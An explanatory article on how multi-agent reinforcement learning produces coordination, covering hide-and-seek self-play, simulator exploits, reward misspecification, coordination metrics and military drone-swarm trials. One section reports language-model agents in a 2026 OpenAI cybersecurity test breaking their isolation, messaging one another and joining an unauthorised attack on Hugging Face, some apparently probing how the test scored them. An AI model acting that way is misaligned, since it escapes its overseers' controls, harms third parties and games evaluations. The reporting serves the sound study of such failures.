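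A related idea, the *coordination graph*, writes the team's value as a sum of terms for linked pairs of agents, $Q_{tot} = \sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$. For the five search aircraft, this takes 160 numbers in a given state instead of 1,024. A single pair term can represent the entire penalty game, which neither VDN nor QMIX can do. But agents can no longer choose their actions separately, and have to exchange messages to find the best combination.

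A recent simulation suggests that large groups can sometimes coordinate without learning. Wilkerson (2026), in *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore—exploit equilibrium allocation*, simulated 200 foragers spreading over patches of differing richness. He compared four kinds of PPO learner (independent, centralised-critic, graph and recurrent) with a fixed rule under which a forager recruits its neighbours to a find until the place gets crowded. A slope of 1 means that foragers gather in exact proportion to a patch's richness. The rule's slope was about 1, while the learners' slopes were between 0.69 and 0.97, so the learners used the rich patches too little. The best learner collected as much as the rule where resources were clustered and more where they were scarce (0.33 against 0.22).

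Wilkerson designed the winning rule himself for this kind of task. He acknowledges that it has a built-in recruitment channel and does not carry over to other reward structures. The comparison also left out VDN and QMIX. Even so, for a fleet whose main job is to spread out, a hand-written rule that an inspector can read is a serious alternative to a trained policy.

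## How training produces strategies nobody specified

In the search example, the boat only drifts. Suppose instead that learning software steers the boat and earns points for staying hidden. If the aircraft learn to start searching in the north-east, where they usually find the boat, the boat learns to avoid the north-east. The aircraft then have to learn a new strategy, and the boat has to adapt to that one in turn.

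Engineers create such a contest through self-play, in which agents train against current or earlier copies of themselves. The opponents improve at the same rate as the learner, so they are rarely too strong or too weak for it to learn from. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) credits self-play with better-than-human results in backgammon, Go and the video games Dota and StarCraft. An autocurriculum is the series of problems that competing agents create for one another, without a teacher to choose them.

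An autocurriculum can cycle through the same strategies without improving them. The boat may move south, the aircraft may follow, and the boat may return to the north-east once the aircraft stop looking there. Including older opponents in training makes such cycles less likely. Scores are not a reliable way to detect them, because in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, two teams that improve equally fast can get the same scores as two teams that have stopped learning.

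### The hide-and-seek experiment

Baker and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, built a simulated game with one to three hiders and one to three seekers. Each game had randomly placed walls, two movable ramps and between three and nine boxes. Agents could move, grab an object and lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96.

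After that, every hider received 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight, and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area. They received no points specifically for using boxes or ramps or for building shelters.

All agents, hiders and seekers alike, shared one policy network, which the researchers trained with PPO and a critic that knew the full state, much as in MAPPO. Up to six stages followed:

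| Stage | Who changed | New behaviour | Total games, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide behind them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building | 110 million |
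| Box surfing | Seekers | Bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building | After box surfing |

The counts are approximate. Agents learned to use ramps another 75 million games after the first shelters, and learned ramp defence another 10 million games after that, but in a separate measurement Baker and colleagues found that ramp defence emerged after 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training.

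The researchers expected ramp defence to be the last stage because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool, and they were surprised when two more stages followed. Box surfing emerged some 270 million games after ramp defence, more than twice as many games as all the earlier stages took together. Anyone who had stopped training at 200 million games would have seen an apparently secure defence and no sign of the strategy that would defeat it. The published curves average three independent runs, which is too few to estimate how often training would stop short of the last stages.

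New skills did not always show up in the scores, either. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock every box. The researchers also had to measure how far the agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many they locked, to follow the stages.

### Division of labour, and what the stages depended on

The shared reward also produced some division of labour. When hiders built a shelter, each often brought its own box. During preparation, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These increases were far from proportional to team size, perhaps partly because the number of boxes was limited. In a simpler version with one fixed room, a hider dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate, who was bringing the ramp inside.

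Teamwork did not drive the series of strategies, however. With randomly placed walls, games between one hider and one seeker went through all six stages, even when the researchers always used seven boxes of fixed shapes. Removing the walls made much more difference. Without them, games between teams of varying size reached four stages, and one-against-one games reached two. In most of these one-against-one games, the hiders never built forts, but ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

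The amount of experience in each training update mattered too. The standard batch contained 64,000 ten-step stretches of play. Halving it made training slower but hardly changed the number of games needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never learned ramp defence in the number of games allowed, according to OpenAI's announcement of the results. Agents trained with a critic that saw only what they could see also never got past ramp use on the same computing budget.

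The same reward therefore led to two, four or six stages, depending on walls and team sizes, and small batches could end the series early. An engineer cannot predict from the reward alone which strategies training will produce, and a small trial run may not reveal them.

The agents' skills were also narrower than they looked. In one follow-up test, an agent had to use the same kinds of boxes to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had already trained at hide-and-seek learned this slightly more slowly than agents with no prior training, and ended with the same score. Baker and colleagues suspect that the building skill was too entangled with the rest of the game to reuse elsewhere.

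### A replication with flying agents

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, rebuilt the game with agents that fly like drones. Ramps are little use to a drone, so the researchers gave the hiders a room with doors and windows that they could block with movable props. They also raised the difficulty through four hand-built levels. The hiders learned to flee and then to shut themselves in. After 3.3 million steps without the levels, they had learned only to flee.

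This supports the original result less than the title suggests. Kamal and colleagues describe a reward for closing a door or window, so shelter building was partly specified in advance, whereas nobody rewarded it in the original. They clearly reproduced the first two stages. They also count the ramp-use stage as reproduced because the seekers flew in through windows, but flying involves no tool, and they report nothing like the last three stages.

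The replication's headline speed-up is also invalid, because it compares steps with whole games. Kamal and colleagues report shelters after 2.3 million steps, against 25 million games in the original. At 240 steps each, those games contain 6 billion steps. The replication may still have needed much less compute, but its levels were easier and it gave extra rewards, so its agents were solving a different problem. The evidence on whether the later stages would appear again in an independently built environment is still limited to the original three runs and a few variants by the same team.

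### Useful strategies nobody foresaw

A surprising strategy may be a legitimate solution that nobody thought of. It may also depend on an error in the simulator, or follow from a reward that leaves out part of what the designer wanted. Engineers need to know which it is, because they may want to keep a legitimate solution but have to fix a faulty simulator or reward.

One of Baker and colleagues' variants gives a fairly clean example of a legitimate solution. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, who gained 3 points for each piece they collected while the hiders lost the same number of points. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance. When the two had finished,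 the third fetched a box to close the trap without blocking their way out.

The strategy broke no rules and did not rely on faulty physics. It depended on the seekers being unable to move for the first 100 steps, so it would be of little use against opponents who could move from the start. The reward was for protecting food, which the hiders did, so a designer who wanted forts would have had to change the game.

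In another variant, a small change in layout led the hiders to learn a different strategy. They earned extra points for eating food that kept reappearing at random places inside a central square. To eat safely, they needed a fort around the entire square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to build one after 15 billion steps of experience. When the sides were a fifth as long, it took 45 billion steps. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Tests on the two smaller squares would have suggested that a larger one needs more training, but not that the agents would settle on a different strategy.

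### Exploited flaws in the simulator

Training rewards a move that works because of a programming error just as it rewards one that would work in reality. Baker and colleagues found their agents "very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies" and give box surfing as an example. Their simulator let an agent push itself along without touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could hold the box and move with it. A real wheeled robot could not do this, because its wheels would push the box backwards as they pushed the robot forwards, and the two together would go almost nowhere.

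Packt Hub's summary of the experiment lists other cases. Hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers found that running a ramp into a wall at the right angle launched them upwards. Before the researchers penalised leaving the area, some hiders ran away endlessly with a box. Kamal and colleagues, using different software, saw seekers pass through walls after high-speed collisions.

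These errors affect both sides in self-play. Once the seekers could surf, the hiders learned to spend their preparation time locking every box. Correcting the physics after training would not remove this behaviour. If engineers transferred those hiders to real robots, they would still waste time defending against an impossible attack.

A policy that depends on a simulated radio link being slightly too reliable, or a simulated sensor's range being slightly too long, would look reasonable in the simulator. Such policies are probably a more common danger for a fleet than absurd exploits, such as an agent passing through a wall, because developers will notice and repair the absurd ones first.

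### Rewards that miss the designer's goal

Even a perfect simulator cannot correct a reward that omits something the designer cares about. The search team can earn a high score by flying so far out that the aircraft cannot get home, because its score has no term for fuel.

Another way to miss the goal is to divide it badly among the agents. Altmann and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the behaviour the designer wants from the group and $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i$ for the specification given to agent $i$. The trouble begins when

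$$\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \hat{\mathcal{F}}_N \neq \mathcal{F}^*,$$

so that every agent can meet its own specification while the group fails to do what the designer intended. Their two grid worlds, one of which is the narrow gap described earlier, show how little this takes.

The other grid world used the same rewards as the gap, and the agents were again trained separately. Two agents had to collect five coins in as few steps as possible. The left agent was equally far from a coin at the top and one at the lower right, and headed for the one at the lower right. The other agent was four steps closer to that coin, took it, and went on to collect the rest, while the left agent trailed behind and collected nothing. The pair needed 20 steps, as many as the second agent would have needed alone. Each agent had headed for its nearest coin, which is a sensible rule for an agent by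 itself. When Altmann and colleagues scattered between 2 and 12 coins at random, similar behaviour appeared in 15 of 20 arrangements.

Each of the two agents took the shortest route to its target, which was the correct solution to the problem its designer had set. Because they started at equal distances from the doorway, they arrived together and blocked each other, and neither reached its target before the simulation stopped at 30 steps.

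The researchers then repaired both cases by hand. With the coins, they changed how a learning agent chose its target, so that a coin counted as further away if the other agent stood on the path to it. The left agent now went up and took the two top coins while its partner took the other three. Over the random arrangements, repairs of this kind saved at least four steps on average. At the gap, they gave one agent an extra place to visit first, which delayed it by two steps. Both agents then reached their targets in 13 steps.

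To make these repairs, someone had to see the failure and understand its cause. The detour also depends on the layout of one map, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that the coin repair can still fail if two paths cross only just before a coin. At the gap, only 6 of 10 training runs converged. Joint training with a shared reward would probably have prevented the trailing, because a wasted agent lowers the team's score. It would not help with the missing fuel term, which the team's reward also lacks.

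### The software agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of several language models by running tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and many of them coordinated in a way that nobody had intended. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to be isolated from the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents took on coordinating roles, and some ran experiments that gave the others information but were likely to ruin their own task. METR concludes that the group reached intermediate goals that a lone agent probably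 could not have. However, the investigators had only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracting them.

In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the answers, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI had not trained the agents as a team for this work, but it had trained its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool. Its review found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels during training,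 and that training had reinforced this.

A fleet of vehicles could repeat part of this pattern. Its developers might test each vehicle as if it were isolated, even though the vehicles share a radio network or data store in use. Vehicles that run the same neural network would also tend to respond alike to the same message. METR suggests that the agents understood very terse messages partly because they were copies of the same or similar models. Training could reinforce an unplanned communication channel in any environment where agents can affect something that others observe.

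The way the attack spread is much less likely to carry over to fleets. Language-model agents can read a request, reason about it for hours and take up a task that nobody gave them. A typical trained controller turns sensor readings into steering commands and at most exchanges short messages that its partners learned to use in the same training, so it has no comparable way to recruit other vehicles. The share of agents that joined the attack therefore does not indicate how often vehicles would act together against instructions. Hide-and-seek is the closer precedent for fleets whose policies learn together from a team reward, although a vehicle that used a language model to plan its mission would have more in common with the agents in the July incident.

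## How to tell whether a team is coordinating

Five aircraft that find the boat quickly may be working together, or they may just be good searchers. A team coordinates if its members' actions depend on one another and the team does better as a result than the same members would working separately. The score alone doesn't show either the dependence or the benefit, because it counts only boats found and steps taken.

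How well a team's score measures its coordination depends on the task. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of players in a cooking game and counted how often one player's action made the other's next useful action possible, for example by leaving an onion on the counter for the other to put in the pot. Among human-agent teams, the number of these exchanges correlated strongly with score (0.81) in a kitchen that needed both players, but only weakly (0.19) in one where either player could cook alone. When trained agents played with copies of themselves in the second kitchen, two types of agent both scored 120, but one averaged 10.2 exchanges and the other 1.8. A search for a boat resembles the second kitchen, since any aircraft can find the boat alone.

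Teams with equal scores can also waste very different amounts of effort. *Coordination Matters* includes a test in which agents choose tasks on a map, and if two choose the same task, the nearer one keeps it and the other loses a turn. In 121 comparisons, two learning methods earned returns within 1% of each other. In 31 of these, one method had at least twice as many clashes as the other, and in 38, one had at least twice as many lost turns. However, a team can also have fewer clashes because it does less. In one simulated warehouse, robots trained with MAPPO made 0.12 deliveries per run, against 2.7 for robots trained with IPPO, which is probably why they had only about a fourteenth as many blocked moves.

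### The Army study of 2018

An early US Army Research Laboratory paper, *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018), simulated three identical predators chasing one prey in a bounded area. The prey had a 25% higher top speed and 33% greater acceleration than the predators, so a lone predator could hardly catch it. All three predators scored whenever any of them touched the prey.

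The researchers compared three kinds of predator. Chasers headed straight for the prey and ignored each other. Spring predators also pursued the prey, but simulated springs linked their positions and velocities, so they were coupled by design. The third kind learned with MADDPG, whose critics receive every agent's actions as input during training. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers switched learning off and recorded 10 test episodes for each kind.

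| Predators | Mean reward (log-scaled) | Influence of an altered predator on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring | 4.29 | Strong |
| Learned (MADDPG) | 13.70 | Minimal |

The learned predators clearly did best, but the size of their lead is unclear. Barton and colleagues label the rewards as log-scaled, yet describe the gap as roughly tenfold. That description fits better if the rewards are not logarithms, since 13.70 is about seven times 1.85. If they were natural logarithms, the ratio would be more than 100,000.

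The last column comes from *convergent cross mapping*, a method that ecologists use to find out whether one changing quantity influences another. If aircraft A influences aircraft B, then B's track contains traces of A's movements. The method therefore tries to reconstruct A's track from B's, which is the reverse of what one might expect. *Causality studied in reconstructed state space. Examples of uni-directionally connected chaotic systems* (2015) sets out the steps:

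1. Describe B's recent movement at each time $t$ by a list of $E$ positions, $\mathbf{b}(t) = (b_t, b_{t-\tau}, \dots, b_{t-(E-1)\tau})$, where $\tau$ is the gap between them.
2. Find the $E+1$ other moments, $t_1, \dots, t_{E+1}$, when B's recent movement was most like this.
3. Look up where A was at those moments and take a weighted average, $\hat{a}_t = \sum_k w_k a_{t_k}$, in which closer matches count for more.
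4. Calculate the correlation between the estimates $\hat{a}_t$ and A's actual positions.

The analyst then repeats this with longer stretches of the record. If A influences B, the correlation should rise towards a stable level as more data are used, which is the "convergence" in the name. *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) adds that the correlation generally converges faster when the influence is stronger.

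Mønster, Fusaroli and colleagues (2016) found in *Inferring causality from noisy time series data* that noise lowers the correlation but affects the rate of convergence less. Synchronised movement can also make one-way influence look as if it runs both ways, according to *Causal Discovery in Symmetric Dynamic Systems with Convergent Cross Mapping* (2025).

Coordination is hard to detect in a chase mainly because predators that follow the same prey move alike, so one predator's track helps predict another's even if they ignore each other. Barton and colleagues therefore made one predator stop pursuing the prey during the tests and move like a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). If the other predators were coordinating with it, its new movements should still have affected theirs. The Spring predators responded strongly, but the learned predators hardly responded.

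The prey could still react to the altered predator and so influence the others, but the Chasers' result suggests that this effect was small. More seriously, the learned predators had never trained with a partner that behaved like a pendulum, so they may have coordinated with normal partners and ignored this one. The test episodes were also 80 times as long as the training episodes (2,000 steps against 25). The study therefore shows that a high score can occur without measurable responses to a partner, but does not rule out other kinds of teamwork. The reverse can also occur, as the Spring predators were tightly coupled but scored much less than the learners.

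In a follow-up paper, *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) proposed rewarding agents for influencing one another, up to a set threshold. They expected that agents rewarded without a limit would produce complicated oscillations and neglect the task, but they reported no experiment. Biswas and colleagues later tested a similar idea in preliminary work, giving agents in the cooking game a bonus for useful exchanges. The agents made more of these exchanges but scored about the same as before.

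Tests for influence between agents can produce many false positives if the agents are still learning. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) paired agents from separate training runs, which could not have influenced each other. They used *transfer entropy*, which measures how much one agent's past improves a prediction of another's next action. When they included all of training, the standard test detected influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another, when about 5% would be normal. Agents explore less as training goes on, so their behaviour drifts, and two unrelated drifts can look like a connection. Leaving out the early phase reduced the false positives to 3.05% in one game but only to 11.8% in the other. Evaluators can avoid this error by freezing the agents' policies before measuring influence,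 as Barton and colleagues did.

### Swapping partners

Evaluators can also run a *partner-swap test*, in which they replace one team member with an agent from another training run and see how the team's results change. Suppose aircraft A and B trained together and take 20 steps on average to find the boat. C and D come from a second run that differed only in its random numbers, and also take 20. If A and C take 30 steps together, the extra 10 probably come from habits that each pair developed in training, since the original pairs were equally good. If A and C also take only 20, either the aircraft do not rely on each other, or both runs produced the same way of working together.

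*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of such habits. Four agents earned points for predicting one another's actions. Agents that could observe their neighbours' previous actions scored between 9.6 and 10, but agents with no observations still scored about 9. They had settled on fixed habits that their partners could predict without observing them. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with unfamiliar ones that followed fixed rules, the scores of every type of team fell to between 4 and 5. Agents with memory could learn to predict such partners, but only if they trained with them from the start.

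A test like the Army laboratory's may also miss fixed habits, because neither agent has to respond to the other. If A always searches the north and B the south, they divide the work well, but a change in A's path has no effect on B. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) measure actions that match at the same moment separately from influence over time. In 37 benchmark scenarios, one often occurred without the other.

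To find out whether the members gain from working together, evaluators can compare the pair with its parts. Let $C_{AB}$ be the number of captures per 100 steps by trained predators A and B, and let R stand for a predator that moves at random. The measure is

$$G = (C_{AB} - C_{RR}) - (C_{AR} - C_{RR}) - (C_{RB} - C_{RR}).$$

It takes the pair's gain over two random predators and subtracts the gain that each member achieves with a random partner. If $G$ is above zero, the pair beats its parts. With invented numbers:

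| Team | Captures per 100 steps | Gain over two random predators |
|---|---|---|
| Two random predators | 2 | 0 |
| A and a random partner | 5 | 3 |
| B and a random partner | 4 | 2 |
| A and B, if they hunt independently | 7 | 5 |
| A and B, if they help each other | 9 | 7 |

In the fourth row, $G = 5 - 3 - 2 = 0$. The pair catches more than three times as many prey as random predators, but all of the gain comes from individual skill. In the last row, $G = 2$, so teamwork accounts for two captures per 100 steps.

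This sum suits a hunt in which captured prey stay in play, because two hunters can then make twice as many captures as one. A search, however, ends with the first find. If each of two aircraft finds the boat within an hour in 60% of searches, two that search independently will find it in 84%, whereas the sum is 120%. Engineers would have to compare a search team with the 84%, because comparing it with the sum would make independent aircraft look as if they were hindering each other.

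### A test with predictions fixed in advance

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, which was under peer review when last revised, applies both tests to two predators hunting two prey. The researchers used 5×5 and 8×8 grids, three speed settings and two stamina settings. They ran 200,000 training episodes for each main condition and repeated this with 10 random seeds. The learners were *tabular*, meaning they stored a separate value for each situation and action instead of using a neural network. Independent predators each had their own table, while centralised predators shared one table covering their 25 joint actions.

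Before measuring coordination in any trained agents, the researchers wrote down twelve predictions and the rules for judging them. They used seven measures, including the partner swap and the pair measure. Three others were how often the predators chased different prey, caught prey together, or flanked it from opposite sides. The last two were how much knowing one predator's move helped predict the other's in the same situation, and how far apart the prey stayed. A pair counted as coordinating only if it outperformed its parts and also caught prey together or flanked it more often than random predators did.

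On the small grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of methods and settings. However, they flanked prey less often in 21 combinations, and in only 2 did the pair do better than its members' individual behaviour would explain. Two predators that each chased the nearest prey, without coordinating, would produce much the same pattern. The 2 exceptions both involved independent learners, and the effect disappeared when the agents stopped making occasional random moves. No pair coordinated on the larger grid.

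Centralised predators coordinated no more than independent ones on either grid, and were usually slower to capture prey. The researchers had also expected more coordination from predators that were slower than the prey or had limited stamina, but found less. Since one predator could catch prey alone, these results may not apply to tasks that require two.

Centralised learning did help in one setting. Normally, each centralised predator chose its move by averaging over its partner's possible moves, which can make good joint actions look bad, as in the penalty game. The researchers also had both predators take the joint action rated best in their table. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this reduced capture time by 42%, from 40.8 steps to 23.7. The pair performed better than its individual members but still didn't meet the study's full definition of coordination. On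 the larger grid, the same rule made predators 6 to 15% slower to capture prey. In 80 to 94% of the situations they encountered there, they had never tried the joint action rated best in their table.

This lack of experience also gave a small programming detail a large effect. Values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions tied for best. In the usual implementation, an independent learner takes the first tied action in its list, a move to the right, while a centralised learner picks one at random. With these defaults on the larger grid, hunts between independent learners ended sooner than hunts between centralised ones in five of six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, the centralised hunts ended sooner in five of the six. An earlier check that the agents could outperform random ones did not reveal the problem, because all of them passed.

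The habit of moving right also made the predators' moves more dependent on each other, without any coordination. An evaluator who measured only dependence would have mistaken this for teamwork. Exact ties are rare in neural networks, so this fault may not affect a modern fleet. But a large fleet will also have tried only a tiny fraction of its joint actions.

### Mapping what a group has learned

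These measures can show that a group coordinates, but not how. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tries to explain how simulated prey that learned to herd together coordinate. The prey lost 1 point on contact with a predator and incurred a small penalty for using energy, but they got no reward for staying in a group.

The researchers started with *feature attribution*, which estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. They used SHAP, a standard method that takes the difference between an output and the average output and divides it among the inputs. The position of the nearest predator had the largest effect on how the prey turned. Hardly any input affected their acceleration.

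Attribution can reflect mere correlation, so the researchers also trained new policies with some inputs removed. The prey still aligned and grouped without information about which way their neighbours were facing, but the group behaviour disappeared when relative positions were removed. Prey with their acceleration fixed at the maximum still herded, so they must have done it mainly by turning.

The *Agent Response Map* then shows what the policy would do at every point in the area. The researchers freeze a moment of the simulation, place an extra, virtual prey at one point and calculate what it would observe there. They feed this observation to the trained network, colour the point according to the output and repeat the process across the area. The real agents cannot see the virtual prey, so it doesn't disturb them.

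The colours changed abruptly along the boundaries of a *Voronoi diagram*, which divides the area into zones, each containing the points closest to one predator. Prey on either side of a boundary turned in opposite directions, and scattered prey converged on the boundaries and moved along them. A prey fleeing its nearest predator eventually reaches a point where another predator is just as close, and going further would bring it nearer to that one. If many prey do this, they gather along the same few boundaries and form a herd.

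Mi and colleagues checked this by measuring how steeply the map's output changed, and found a gradient of about 40 near the boundaries and less than 5 elsewhere. They also measured how far the prey were from the nearest boundary. With the predators held still, this distance settled at about 0.05 in the simulation's units. It fluctuated when the predators moved and recovered within 30 seconds after they stopped. Three hand-written flocking models, including Reynolds' boids, settled at about 0.10 and strayed further after a sudden push. The comparison supports the claim that the boundary matters to the learned prey's behaviour, but it doesn't show that they flock better, since Reynolds designed his rules for a different purpose.

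Mi and colleagues also mapped robots that learned to fill a star or a letter B. Here they coloured each point by the critic's estimate of future reward. The estimates were highest in the empty interior at first, and the peak moved towards the edge as the robots filled the shape. This is less surprising than the herding result, because the robots were already rewarded for staying inside the shape and exploring its empty parts.

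The maps do not explain why prey also flocked when there were no predators, and therefore no boundaries between zones. The input-removal test did not separate the positions of predators from those of other prey, so it is unclear whether the prey responded to each other or only to the same threats. Because the real agents cannot react to the probe, a map also omits the feedback between an agent and its group. Each map covers only one moment and one arrangement of agents. The mapped prey had no memory, but an aircraft that remembers where it has searched could respond differently at the same point on two visits. It would therefore need a separate map for each history.

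### Coordination measures in fleet testing

A pass-or-fail test can show whether a fleet kept its aircraft apart or found the boat in time. Coordination measures would help engineers judge how much that result depends on particular vehicles working together. If five aircraft do no better as a team than five searching independently, a hand-written search pattern might replace the learned policy with little loss of performance. If they do much better, losing one aircraft could reduce the team's performance by more than a fifth, and engineers should test for that.

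Partner swaps would be especially useful before a software update. During an update, some aircraft may run the new policy while others still run the old one. Each version could pass every test in a fleet running only that version, and the two could still work badly together.

The pair measure needs more runs as the number of aircraft grows. Five aircraft, each either trained or moving at random, make 32 possible teams. Testing the fully trained team, the all-random team and the five teams with one trained member takes only seven sets of runs, but doesn't show which aircraft depend on each other.

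Response maps could help engineers choose test cases. Where the map changes abruptly, a small error in an aircraft's estimated position could reverse its turn, so starting some tests near those points would probably expose more faults than the same number of random starts. The evidence for all these methods so far comes from games and simulations, so engineers would also have to check how well they work with noisy sensor data from real vehicles.

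## What is known about learned coordination in defence fleets

Several armed forces have flown groups of uncrewed aircraft, and their announcements usually credit "autonomy" or "AI". Those words can describe either a route computed by an optimiser or a trained network. An account is evidence of learned coordination only if it shows that the vehicles learned to act together, not just that they flew together or that one of them learned to fly. It also matters whether the coordination took place in a simulator, in a trial or in military service.

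### Group flights with undisclosed software

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. On 26 October 2026, several of them flew in formation for the first time under the control of Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI. They also practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Shield AI's statement gave neither the number nor the type of aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. These details matter because two jets of one type would be much easier to coordinate than six of two types. UA.News also does not explain how Shield AI developed the coordination.

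Flying in formation doesn't require learning. A following aircraft $i$ can keep its place by steering towards the point

$$\mathbf{p}_i^{*} = \mathbf{p}_L + \mathbf{R}(\psi_L)\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_L$ is the leader's position, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed offset (say, 200 metres behind and 100 to the right) and $\mathbf{R}(\psi_L)$ rotates that offset to match the leader's heading $\psi_L$. An ordinary autopilot can do the rest. Joint tactics are harder, but hand-written rules can assign roles to aircraft as well.

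In a statement quoted in Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*, the company describes the formation flight as one of two firsts in three weeks. In the other test, an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to an uncrewed jet, whose software determined how to carry them out. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that only one YFQ-44A, one of the two CCA models, took part. The test examined how a person commands one aircraft and involved no coordination between uncrewed ones.

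Other descriptions of Hivemind don't settle whether its coordination is learned. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a test in which operators loaded mission plans before launch and the aircraft changed their paths and rearranged the whole formation when new instructions arrived. A planner could do this by recomputing routes, and a learned policy might do it too. The word "training" is also ambiguous. FlightGlobal's *General Atomics YFQ-42A logs first flight in Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort* reports that General Atomics, which makes the other CCA model, spent five years "training" its flight software on an older aircraft. This may mean machine learning, or only years of test flights and corrections.

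The programme also has a second software supplier, RTX Collins, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Both companies build to a common government-owned architecture, which should help their products work on different aircraft but doesn't ensure that two separately developed controllers will behave well together. If the Air Force ever flew both controllers in one formation, it would have the kind of fleet in which Altmann and colleagues expected trouble, one assembled from separate parts.

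In December 2025, the Hivemind software flew two BQM-177A jets, which normally serve as targets for gunnery and missile practice, in a US Navy test over a sea range in California. According to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, the two real jets shared a scenario with a virtual crewed fighter, which led the mission, and two simulated opponents. The real jets defended assigned areas when the simulated opponents approached. Tests of this kind expose the software to real wind, engines and radio delays, but the opponents behave only as their simulation allows. *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a fuller account in Southern Maryland News Net, reports that the jets "responded according to their mission tasking" but gives no figures for failed runs. Shield AI (2026) calls the flight the capstone of a test campaign that lasted several months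 and began with a flight to check the basic controls.

In 2024, Hivemind also flew only two real aircraft, a pair of smaller jets, in coordinated manoeuvres. Shield AI's president said in the announcement that the algorithms were not limited to two aircraft and that the number "could have been 4, 8, 16, 32, and so on". The software may well accept 32 aircraft, but a flight with two reveals little about crowding or about reactions that pass from one neighbour to the next, because two aircraft form only one pair, while 32 form 496.

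Shield AI hopes that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. If the update retrained a joint policy, the previous day's flight would have tested a different policy from the one now in use. The Navy project, by comparison, took 16 months to reach its two-jet test. The CCA fleet is still some way from service in large numbers. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that the aircraft were about to join their first large exercise, and the Air Force plans to have 500 ready for combat by 2032.

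### The British and US Army trials

In September 2026, Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reported that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a group of eight uncrewed aircraft. Two industry teams supplied competing versions of the system, one led by BlueBear, which Saab owns, and the other by Applied Intuition. Soldiers now operate the system, and the Army plans more trials in 2026 and 2027. These experiments are stronger evidence of practical use than a single demonstration by a manufacturer, because the operators had time to encounter ordinary faults.

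Dstl says the project drew on more than a decade of research in AI, autonomy and swarming, but does not say whether either team's aircraft learned to coordinate. A senior officer it quotes describes true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups", a definition that would also fit a system with a central planner. Dstl publishes no success rates, and no comparison of the two versions with each other or with the same aircraft controlled separately.

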